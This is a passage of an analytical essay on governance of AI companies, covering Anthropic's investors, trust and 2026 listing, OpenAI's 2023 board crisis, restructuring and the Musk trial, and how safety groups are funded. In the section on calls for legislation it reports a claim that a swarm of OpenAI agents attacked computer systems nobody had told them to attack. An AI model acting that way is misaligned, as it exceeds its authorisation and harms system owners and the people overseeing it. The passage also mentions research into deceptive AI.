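To support the first step, Amodei writes that slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Goertzel made much the same argument in 2010 for building early systems and learning from them.

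The analogy also counts against Anthropic. If the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about these risks, the company spent its first years helping to speed up AI before it could do much of the research meant to justify this. Anthropic could correctly reply that nobody can build a leading model without first building weaker ones, but the harm from extra competition still came before any benefit.

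The third step is the weakest. Amodei wants outside evaluators, from organisations such as METR, who would have access like an employee's without owning anything. Mowshowitz writes that the laboratories have so far given evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect intellectual property. So ownership still has an advantage, but a law guaranteeing access might provide the same benefit without adding another competitor.

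The fourth step is hard to dispute. OpenAI raised about $135 million in donations. According to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026), Anthropic had nearly $900 billion in computing commitments by November 2026, more than 6,000 times as much. Much of that computing will serve customers. A research team would need only a small part of it, but would also need somebody to build the model.

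### The first investors

In 2011, Tallinn told Karnofsky that the world needed more safety-conscious research groups. Ten years later, Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in Anthropic's first funding round. According to one critic, Karnofsky, who had once advised donors to withhold money from the Singularity Institute, advised Moskovitz to invest. About a year later, Sam Bankman-Fried invested $500 million through his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, and received non-voting shares.

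Tallinn defended investing in Anthropic in an online discussion in 2025. His policy is roughly to invest in AI companies and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argued that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would probably have taken venture capital from the start if he had refused. He thought it could have raised as much without him, perhaps at a higher valuation. He also gives more when he is richer, and he expects his donations to be needed most if AI advances quickly.

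His impression was that Amodei and the other founders did not want venture capitalists' profit motive to play a large part in their early strategy. They may have shared Yudkowsky's 2004 worry about investors' questions, though not necessarily because of him. But sympathetic investors could protect the founders only until Anthropic needed more money than those investors could supply.

This impression also weakens Tallinn's main defence. If the founders chose him because he would not push them towards profit, venture capital could not have fully replaced his money. His investment probably had more effect on Anthropic, good or bad, than he claimed.

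Tallinn conceded that it was fair to criticise people who worry about AI and invest in it anyway. He was thinking of what happens if investors who reason alike all follow the same policy. If ten people each supply a tenth of a company's funding, and each believes that somebody else would fill the gap, then each can say that refusing would change nothing, even though together they fund the whole company.

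The computer scientist Wei Dai declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans or take part in something he thought increased the risk of catastrophe. He also feared that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company.

Another critic argued that Tallinn and Moskovitz had made it easier for Anthropic to start, and that people worried about AI should have withheld their support and coordinated to stop another AGI company from being founded. The critic accepted that this would have alienated the founders and left the community with no influence over them. The critic also suggested that investors with doubts about a company publish them before investing, because speaking out becomes socially harder afterwards.

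Tallinn agreed that the risk of signalling approval had made him hesitate, and said he had discussed it with Yudkowsky before investing. He was still unsure whether the overall effect was good, but he did not think it would obviously have been better to refuse.

Tallinn's policy has worked extremely well financially. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* puts Anthropic's value at around $20 billion in 2024, and its outstanding shares were worth as much as $1.5 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026. A $1 million stake bought at the 2024 price would have grown to as much as $75 million, less any dilution. Tallinn had said that he could not easily sell such shares, so his policy would fail if AGI arrived very soon. The stock listing makes it easier to turn them into donations, but if Anthropic shortened the time available for safety research, donations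 can't restore it.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

DeepMind's founders never got an outside body with voting shares in their company. Anthropic's founders created one, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and chooses some of its directors. They set it up as follows:

1. The Trust has five trustees, with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic's board appointed the first five. Trustees serve for one year at a time and choose their own successors, in consultation with Anthropic.
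2. The Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect and remove certain directors. The stock pays the trustees nothing, and they cannot sell it.
3. The Trust's power grew in stages. As *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes the original terms, it would elect three of five directors after May 2027, or eight months after Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first.
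4. Anthropic seems to have passed $6 billion by the first half of 2024. Directors chosen by the Trust became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined what was by then a seven-member board.

Hardly anyone can hold the trustees to account. Anthropic's lawyers say the company can sue them, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that shareholders are unlikely to sue trustees for allowing something unsafe but profitable.

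The trustees are also less separate from the company than the structure suggests. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a law professor and former judge, became a trustee in January 2026 and stepped down to join Anthropic before the end of the year. Nothing shows that the prospect of the job affected his decisions. Still, a trustee who might want to work for the company has some reason not to upset its managers. Requiring former trustees to wait before joining would remove the doubt.

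Shareholders may also be able to change the Trust without its consent. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes three ways to amend it:

- The trustees and the shareholders agree.
- The trustees and the directors agree, but only before the Trust can elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough majority of shareholders votes for the change, whatever the trustees think.

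Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is subject to a failsafe for investors, and the majority needed to use it grows over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that outsiders could not assess the failsafe without knowing how large a majority it required, and that Amazon and Google might hold enough shares to reach that majority easily. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* later recorded that, until November 2025, one of the two ways to use the failsafe required 75% of certain votes.

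### What the listing changed

On 18 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering at $83 a share. It sold about 956 million new shares, raising $79 billion, and existing shareholders sold another 24 million. Big companies including Google and Nvidia bought a further $26 billion of shares privately.

The new share structure addresses part of the essay's objection. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that strategic partners generally receive Class N shares, which have no general vote. Public investors have one vote per share. The seven founders own only about 10% of the company, but they jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters.

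If the old 75% rule still applied and counted the founders' votes, other shareholders could not change the Trust without the founders' support. The founders would need about half of the remaining votes to change it. The structure would therefore protect the Trust better from investors than from the founders.

The founders also have a great deal of influence over the board, as Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes it:

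| Seats | Who fills them | Who can block the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The Trust | Nobody |
| Three | Other shareholders, with the founders holding 50.1% of the votes | The founders |
| One | The Trust nominates a candidate | The board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control |

Anthropic says the Trust elects a majority of the company's board, but if the founders stay united, the Trust can count on only three of the seven votes. If the trustees wanted to delay a dangerous model for a year and the chief executive refused, the Trust could not dismiss him, though it could replace its three directors with people who would vote to do so. They would need a fourth vote, and the seventh director may side with the founders. The Trust can't remove that director without the consent of the nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei.

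This matters less if the founders are the people most likely to want a delay, and the arrangement makes it very hard for investors to overrule them. It protects much less against the founders' own mistakes. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, after most of the founders have left and their special share has ended, the board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. That would slow down anyone trying to take over the company, including shareholders with good reason to replace the directors.

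The Trust has so far used its power to appoint directors. Removing one, or insisting on a candidate the founders opposed, would be a harder test of that power.

### Pressure that votes do not stop

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic weakened the wrong group. They limited ordinary shareholders' power but gave large financial interests to staff and technology companies they couldn't do without. Both groups can exert pressure without a vote, because skilled employees can leave and suppliers can withhold computing power.

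The private share sale fits this argument well, because Nvidia, AMD and several other buyers make chips or other parts for AI computers, and would probably sell less if Anthropic trained fewer models. Anthropic also has to pay for its computing. The $105 billion it raised in November covers about 12% of its $900 billion in commitments, and the rest has to come from customers, lenders or further share sales. A year's delay would make it harder to get money from any of these sources.

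The founders have pledged to give 80% of their shares to charity. Their combined stake was worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, so they would keep about $30 billion, or more than $4 billion each. The pledge is very generous, but it leaves them with a large financial interest in the share price.

Staff do not always push towards profit, though. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites reporting that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI think their strongest internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic in September, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day of the listing and called for a ban on AI systems that improve themselves.

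### The calls for legislation

In September 2026, Amodei asked AI companies to slow down. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. He proposed placing outside evaluators in every leading company, setting common limits agreed between companies and democratic governments, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian states. Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Musk backed the general direction. By the end of the month, the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

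On 30 November, twelve days after Anthropic priced its shares, Amodei called on Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. He wrote, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Under his proposal, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block dangerous training or releases.

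Other company heads made similar appeals that week. Altman and Brockman wanted limits on how far AI could exceed human ability, and wanted each company to prove its safeguards before it passed the next limit. Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep people in control of AI. Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly the White House's head of AI policy, opposed Amodei both times. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He argued that they were the leading developers, so they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. He thought product liability and the market already disciplined them, and he accused them of wanting an exemption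 from competition law so they could form a cartel. In November he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain.

### Did Amodei concede that structure is not enough?

The Trust and the founders' votes can restrain only Anthropic, whereas a regulator like the one Hibbard wanted in 2003 could also restrain its competitors. Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes him calling this "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

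If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up half of it. The twelve months of tests that the ten-person team wanted would leave the company nine months behind, with hundreds of billions of dollars of computing still to pay for. Even if the board is free to approve a delay, the company may not be able to afford one.

But Anthropic did delay for six weeks without a law requiring it, so its structure did not prevent a short pause. Sacks also has a point about responsibility. Because the founders and the Trust are in control, Anthropic cannot blame its shareholders if it trains a model that its leaders think is too dangerous. It can blame only competition and its own belief that a less careful company would take its place. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but the people who would have to make that judgment have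 staked their company on the opposite view.

The 2026 essays are consistent with his earlier strategy, which always included calling for regulation, but they show that he no longer expects companies to copy good practices quickly enough voluntarily. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

The charge of regulatory capture is strongest when it concerns cost. If the required tests and audits cost $30 million a year, they would take about 0.03% of what Anthropic raised in November, but half the money of a start-up with $60 million. In October, Sacks had also attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported that the bill covered models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and that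 he warned this would eventually include most of Silicon Valley. A fixed threshold does catch smaller companies as computing gets cheaper, as Hibbard's would have done. Legislators could prevent this by raising the threshold regularly, although a small company's model can still be dangerous.

The charge explains Amodei's motives less well. He wants the government to be able to block Anthropic's own models, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm or stopping states from passing stricter laws. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would have little reason to ask for any of this. But Anthropic would benefit if the rules kept new rivals small, so Congress should not leave the drafting to Anthropic's staff.

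Other critics thought Amodei had asked for too little. Greg Casar, a Texas congressman, responded that the country should ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do so, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable because he thinks that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz replied that the first reason applies to a pause by one country but not to one that every country joined. The second reason would apply even to a worldwide pause, but Mowshowitz found no explanation in the essay of why Amodei believed it.

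## 2023 to 2026: OpenAI's non-profit control is tested

OpenAI's non-profit board used its strongest power in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Although the board had full legal control of the company, Altman returned five days later, and most of the directors who had voted against him soon left. Anthropic's trustees have not yet tried to remove a director or overrule the founders.

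### Five days in November

The six-member board included Altman and Greg Brockman, who ran the company, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, did not work for OpenAI.

At the request of other directors, Sutskever wrote a report on Altman's leadership. Piedmont Exedra (2026), which covered the later trial, quotes his accusation that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying". He also accused Altman of creating an environment that was bad for developing safe AGI. Sutskever and the three outside directors then voted 4–0 for dismissal. Fan and Nguyen trace what followed:

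- **17 November.** OpenAI announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned as president the same day.
- **18 November.** Investors and staff put pressure on the board, which was soon said to want both men back.
- **19 November.** The board instead appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive.
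- **20 November.** Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned.
- **22 November.** Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs. The new board consisted of D'Angelo, the former US Treasury Secretary Larry Summers, and Bret Taylor, whom the staff had asked for by name in their letter.

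### Why the board gave way

In 2000, Yudkowsky planned for a walkout that would have needed public code and a new funder. To walk out, OpenAI's staff needed only Microsoft, which had promised all of them jobs, already supplied OpenAI's computers and held a licence to OpenAI's technology.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said of OpenAI that his company was "below them, above them and around them". When lawyers asked him about this at the trial, he said he had meant the technology, according to Courthouse News. He added that if OpenAI had collapsed, the AI it was developing would not have disappeared, because Microsoft had a stake in it.

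The employees also had money at risk. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recounts that during the crisis, investors began to pull out of deals to buy staff shares and considered valuing OpenAI's shares at zero. A sale of staff shares closed in February 2024 at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Ignoring dilution, an employee with $1 million of shares at the old price could sell them for about $2.8 million, but the same shares might have been worth nothing if the company had collapsed.

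But money may not have been the main reason 96% of the staff signed. They wrote that the directors lacked competence, judgement and care for the mission, and they rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to be safe. The board had also told them very little, and Nadella said he could not get a straight answer from the directors either. A board that had explained its evidence might have kept more of the staff on its side, so the crisis doesn't prove that every charity board would have lost.

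The two sides still disagreed when they testified in 2026. McCauley described resistance to oversight, dishonesty and complaints from senior leaders. Piedmont Exedra quotes her as saying, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." Such doubts are a serious problem for a board of outsiders, which learns about the company mostly from the CEO it is supposed to supervise. Altman blamed "misunderstandings" and denied trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

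Nadella thought jealousy or poor communication might explain Altman's dismissal, and called the board's handling of it "amateur city", as California Insider reported. He denied demanding Altman's return and said he had tried to stabilise OpenAI. A lawyer for Elon Musk told ABC7 News that Microsoft had been instrumental in bringing Altman back and choosing the new board. Nadella's denial may be true, but it matters little, because he did not need to demand anything once every OpenAI employee had an offer from Microsoft.

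Sutskever, who voted to reinstate Altman, testified that he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. He called his reversal "a Hail Mary". If the board had refused to reinstate Altman, the charity might have kept legal control of a nearly empty company while its researchers worked for Microsoft, whose directors answer to shareholders. Reinstating him was therefore a defensible way to serve the charity's purpose. But a board that needs the staff's consent to dismiss the chief executive has much less power than OpenAI's structure suggested.

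Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness Team, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment Team, which was researching how to control very powerful AI, shortly after Sutskever left in May 2024. It dissolved Campbell's team late that year.

### The plan to end the charity's control

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) and end the charity's control of it. According to Not For Private Gain, a group of critics, the charity would have become a separate philanthropic organisation with no explicit connection to AI safety. It would have received a "significant" shareholding in return. The plan would reportedly also have removed the caps on investors' profits. OpenAI argued that donations and capped investments could not cover the cost of developing AGI.

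In an open letter in April 2025, critics of the plan, including three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop it. They argued that it would remove most of the safeguards that OpenAI itself had called important to its charitable purpose. A separate coalition of non-profits, foundations and labour leaders petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that month. In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the petition rested on "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles.

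The attorneys general, unlike the critics, could go to court over the charity's purpose. Bonta's office spent a year and a half investigating the original plan and then a revised one. In October 2025, California and Delaware let OpenAI go ahead, subject to conditions. Delaware issued a statement of no objection, and Bonta said he would not oppose the plan in court, as Fortune (2025) reported.

| | Before the restructuring | Plan of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
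|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the company | The charity's board | The company's own board | The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation |
| The charity's financial claim | Profits above the caps | A "significant" shareholding | About 26% of the company, worth $130 billion |
| Limit on investors' returns | A fixed multiple of their investment | Reportedly none | None for Microsoft |
| What directors must weigh on safety | The charity's mission comes first | Shareholders' interests and public benefit | Only the mission |

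Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) gives the foundation's share and its value. The control works as follows:

1. The foundation holds special "Class N" shares and can appoint and remove the company's directors. The company's charter restricts amendments that would disproportionately harm the holder of those shares.
2. On safety and security issues, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission. The agreement signed with the California Attorney General (2025) expressly forbids them to consider shareholders' financial interests.
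3. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees the development of OpenAI's technology. It can stop the release of a new product, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).
4. Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors had to be people who did not sit on the company's board. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) specifies that one of them must be the committee's chair.
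5. The attorneys general receive advance notice of significant changes in governance, and regular meetings with the foundation's board and senior staff.

### What the new rules would do in another crisis

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) counted 20 concessions in the two states' agreements and called the mission-only duty the most important. This duty requires OpenAI's directors, unlike those of an ordinary PBC, to ignore what a safety delay would cost shareholders. In the earlier example of the ten-person team, the directors could not reject twelve more months of tests merely because investors would lose money.

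Someone still has to decide which decisions count as safety issues. Whether to release a new model is obviously one. But directors could treat disbanding a safety team, or giving its computers to a product team, as an ordinary budget decision and take profit into account.

The overlap between the boards is a bigger weakness. If the foundation had eight directors and six also sat on the company's board, it would satisfy the rule about two separate directors. But those two could not outvote the other six, who would have to discipline themselves. This makes the committee's power to block a release more important, since its chair, at least, has no seat on the company's board.

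Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the company. The old board tried to do so in 2023 and failed. That failure supports his conclusion better than the reason he gave, and none of the five conditions above would stop the staff from leaving together.

### What the charity gained and lost

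OpenAI's non-profit gave up its claim on profits above the caps on investors' returns in exchange for equity in the company, so its wealth now depends on the value of those shares.

Suppose, for illustration, that the caps on payouts to investors and staff totaled $1 trillion, and that they received all of the company's value up to that amount. The charity would have done better under the old structure only if the company was worth more than about $1.35 trillion.

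| Value of the company | Foundation's 26% | Charity's share under the old limits |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $130 billion | Nothing |
| $1 trillion | $260 billion | Nothing |
| $1.35 trillion | $351 billion | $350 billion |
| $5 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $4 trillion |

The break-even point is always about 1.35 times the combined limits. New share issues would dilute the 26% and so increase the old structure's advantage. The exchange was reasonable if OpenAI becomes an ordinary successful technology company, but if AGI makes it far more valuable than that, the charity gave up most of the money.

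The foundation also gave up a limit on Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's first agreements excluded any technology that OpenAI developed after reaching AGI, but Nadella testified that the 2025 restructuring gave Microsoft rights to that technology and ended the cap on its returns. He acknowledged that Microsoft now held a larger stake in the company than the foundation did, and said this was because Microsoft had taken the risk.

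### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who by then had a competing AI company, sued in 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves and of breaching a charitable trust, a legal duty to use donated money for its intended purpose. He accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted up to $150 billion to go to OpenAI's charity, Altman and Brockman to lose their posts, and the for-profit company to be dismantled.

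In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while the case continued. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025) reports that she called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust. In January 2026 she found the claim strong enough to go to trial before a jury, whose verdict would be only advisory.

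On 18 May, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors unanimously decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted their finding the same day and said there was substantial evidence for it, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

OpenAI won the case, but neither the jury nor the judge decided whether it had betrayed its charitable purpose or whether its conversion was proper. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a law firm's account of the case, explains that the verdict form put the question of timing first and told jurors to stop if they found that a claim had been brought too late. The jurors therefore never considered whether a charitable trust existed, whether anyone had breached it, or whether Microsoft had helped.

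The cut-off dates for Musk's three claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. Such deadlines are awkward for donors when a charity changes gradually, as OpenAI did. It created its company in 2019, took money from Microsoft in 2019, 2021 and 2023, and ended Microsoft's cap in 2025. A donor who sued in 2019 would have been told that the charity was still in control, but waiting to see whether that control meant anything risked missing the deadline.

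Musk promised to appeal. On 19 May he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, because he could not normally appeal while other parts of the case, including his competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims, were unfinished. In July the judge appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute. By mid-August she had not entered the separate judgment, and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. On 26 November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still mentioned only that he had said he would appeal. The appeal that Musk's company xAI has filed against OpenAI concerns trade secrets, not the charity.

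### What witnesses said about the structure

Musk testified that he had not opposed a for-profit arm as such, but that "the tail shouldn't wag the dog". He said the arm was supposed to have limited profits and to disappear once OpenAI had worked out AGI, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. His lawyers argued that the charity had become a "shell" after its staff and intellectual property moved to the company. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had supported a for-profit company, that he objected only when it succeeded without him, and that his donations came with no conditions. The founders' emails from 2017, in which Musk asked for majority control, support the claim that he had supported a for-profit company.

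Nadella gave the most useful evidence on how an investor can gain influence without a vote. Microsoft invested $13 billion in three stages and bargained each time. It obtained a licence to sell OpenAI's technology, a say in "major decisions" affecting that business, and the right to place 20 Microsoft employees inside OpenAI. In future it may place one for every ten OpenAI staff, which would have meant 70 people at the 700-person company of 2023.

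David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, told the court that a charity's board should not tolerate a chief executive who withholds information or skips a safety review. He assumed Musk's lawyers could prove Altman had done those things. He also testified that in the 2023 investment and the 2025 restructuring, the charity gave up significant value without properly assessing what it got in return. OpenAI called three experts to rebut him, according to ABC7 News, and the court never had to choose between them.

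Microsoft's lawyer pointed out that the foundation's stake was now worth about $200 billion, and asked Schizer whether there was any part of its mission OpenAI could not pursue for lack of money. Schizer answered that it could have had more. If the foundation could spend even 1% of that each year, it would have $2 billion for research or grants, 4,000 times the Singularity Institute's budget in 2011. But the directors of 2023 did not fail for lack of grant money, so a better answer would have been that the mission also depends on control.

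Campbell agreed under cross-examination that OpenAI needed huge amounts of computing to develop commercial products, but said that it did not necessarily need them to achieve its mission. That contradicts the premise of OpenAI's Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge. If Campbell was right, the charity had accepted Microsoft's terms to pay for computing that its mission did not require.

### How legal scholars explain the failure

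The term "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who were writing about publicly traded companies. In their theory, a bidder offers to buy such a company, planning to make it more profitable by doing something harmful. Each small shareholder knows that one vote will hardly affect the result, so even those who dislike the harm accept the money. Managers who fear a bid then adopt the harmful policy themselves.

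OpenAI did not have many small shareholders in 2023, so *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adapts the theory to irreplaceable staff and suppliers who hold shares, which it calls "superstakeholders". The evidence comes mainly from the 2023 crisis, and the chapter's explanation of why the board misjudged its position is openly speculative.

Testing the theory would require separating the effect of the shares from the effect of being irreplaceable. If salaried researchers without shares would have revolted just as readily, out of loyalty to Altman or anger at the board, then equity was not the cause. It would also be evidence against the theory if staff used the same power to make a company accept an expensive delay. Reports in 2026 that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to hold back their strongest models suggest this could happen, though neither company seems to have given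 up much revenue yet.

The chapter suggests that a company could give staff more shares if it met safety goals over, say, three years. But somebody would have to measure safety honestly, and a danger might appear only after staff had received the shares. Alternatively, the company could borrow money to pay staff and suppliers in cash. The lenders might forgive the debt if the company met its social goals, or receive shares if it abandoned them. Few lenders would accept that, since even OpenAI's potential donors had been keener to invest than to donate.

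Fan and Nguyen instead want the law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI start-up. They base this on case studies of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose unusual structures they consider full of conflicts of interest. A legal requirement would stop founders from abolishing the committee when it became inconvenient. But a committee at OpenAI in 2023 would have faced the same threat of mass resignation, and the requirement would not have covered Microsoft, where the staff planned to go, because it is not a start-up.

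OpenAI's current committee partly tests the proposal to require start-ups by statute to have committees that can block products. If it blocked an important product and the company obeyed, that would support the claim that such committees can work. But it would weaken the case for requiring them by statute, since OpenAI accepted its committee in a negotiated agreement. If such committees never blocked anything, even when their own experts advised it, the proposal would look much less useful.

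Weiss is more sceptical of special structures. He argues that formal control, such as the right to appoint directors, can give little power when someone else controls the money, computers or knowledge that a company needs. He also distinguishes directors who have bad motives from directors who lack the information to judge a risk. Removing investors from the board may solve the problem of motives but leave directors less informed. McCauley's complaint about depending on Altman for information fits this argument.

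Weiss's case against profit caps also looks stronger after the trial. He had argued that investors can profit through other dealings with the company. Nadella described three ways Microsoft earns money from OpenAI: payments for cloud computing, a share of profits and the return on its investment. A cap on investment returns would not have covered the cloud payments. If an investor gave up a profitable computing contract because of a cap, that would be evidence against Weiss, but a cap gives investors no reason to do so.

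Weiss is less convincing when he warns that unusual structures may drive away the capital and talent that responsible AI companies need. Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI while a charity controlled it and investors' returns were capped, and Anthropic sold $79 billion of new shares in its stock market listing with its Long-Term Benefit Trust in place. He could reply that these were two of the world's most sought-after companies and that ordinary start-ups would struggle to get such terms. OpenAI's decision to drop Microsoft's cap also suggests that the cap made raising money harder. Settling the question would require comparing the terms offered to similar, less famous AI start-ups with and without these structures.

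## 2022 to 2026: safety research organisations choose between donors and customers

OpenAI and Anthropic took investors' money because leading AI models cost far more than donors would give. Studying or testing those models is much cheaper. When Apollo Research launched in London in 2023 to look for deception in AI models, it had eight researchers and engineers and was $1.4 million short for its first year. A few donors could cover that, so a group like Apollo can choose between donors and customers.

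### The case for customers

In *Don't default to nonprofit* (2026), Manifund urged people starting AI safety projects to consider forming a company. Manifund is itself a charity, and runs a website where donors fund projects. It worries that a few trusted grantmakers decide who gets money, and doubts that the field can find a hundred times as many grantmakers if funding for AI safety grows a hundredfold. A company can grow without grantmakers' approval if customers like what it sells. It can also sell shares to raise money and offer them to recruits.

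Customers also respond faster than donors. A charity typically raises money every three to twelve months from people who have to guess how much good its work will eventually do, while a customer knows whether a product is useful and can stop paying within days. Karnofsky had wanted the Singularity Institute to sell something to prove its ability, whereas Manifund mainly wants continuing feedback from customers.

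Profits can also pay for later safety work. Dustin Moskovitz could fund AI safety because he had co-founded Facebook, and Manifund hopes that people who start companies now will fund future safety groups.

Manifund partly follows its own advice by charging a 5% fee on donations, which brings in $500,000 on $10 million of donations. This income stops if donors no longer find the site useful, but they could find it very useful while funding bad projects through it.

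Manifund says a company can make money while harming the world, for example by selling addictive products or lobbying for rules that keep out competitors. It calls revenue a useful proxy for a founder's real goal, but warns that investors may not see it that way. It thinks public benefit corporation status gives some protection from investors, but not enough.

The essay's estimate of what charitable status is worth is less convincing. A donor who pays 37% tax can give a charity $100 for the same cost as investing $63 in a company, so the charity gets 59% more. Manifund thinks a 10% greater chance of growing tenfold would be worth "way more" than that. If the company starts at size 1, its expected size is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.9, compared with 1.59 for the charity. The company is only about 20% larger on average, and nine times out of ten it ends up smaller. If the extra chance of growth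 is below about 6.5%, the charity is larger on average. Some of the larger company's staff would also be selling its product instead of doing research.

### Work that has no buyer

Companies pay for tools that help them ship products or avoid embarrassing failures. They have less reason to pay for evidence that a product should not ship, or for research on models that nobody has built yet. Published findings are also hard to sell because anyone can read them.

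Manifund accepts much of this. It says donors are a better fit for published research, public advocacy and work on behalf of those who can't pay, and that a watchdog for AI developers probably shouldn't take the developers' money. Those exceptions cover a large part of AI safety work, so its advice is narrower than the title suggests.

The essay's main author, Carol, also posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum. A grantmaker at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, agreed there that founders should consider starting companies but thought the essay underrated charities. The grantmaker argued that if money for AI safety is about to become plentiful, this may be the easiest time in history to start an ambitious charity. The grantmaker also questioned whether companies reward good work more accurately, because a company's board decides what the founder's work is worth and has less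 freedom than a grantmaker to put the mission first.

One of Carol's colleagues replied that raising money for two of their own projects had taken weeks or months, while each funder asked why the other was not paying. The grantmaker expected this problem to ease once funders had more money than good projects. Carol was less sure, because grantmakers who fear funding something harmful will still hesitate with a bigger budget. Both may be right, because a well-known group will probably find money easily while an unknown one may still wait months for an answer.

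The colleague suggested a way to create buyers for work that has none. New groups would form companies and raise early money from a range of investors, and large foundations would later pay for whatever proved useful. Grantmakers would still have to judge the work, so the shortage that worries Manifund would remain. But they would judge results instead of plans, and investors would bear the cost of failures.

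### METR stays with donors

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral outside organisation should develop tests for AI models, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. The group she founded began inside another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent as METR in December 2023.

METR is still a non-profit. Its donors include large foundations, the UK's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It accepts no money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. METR says independent funding lets it choose the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate.

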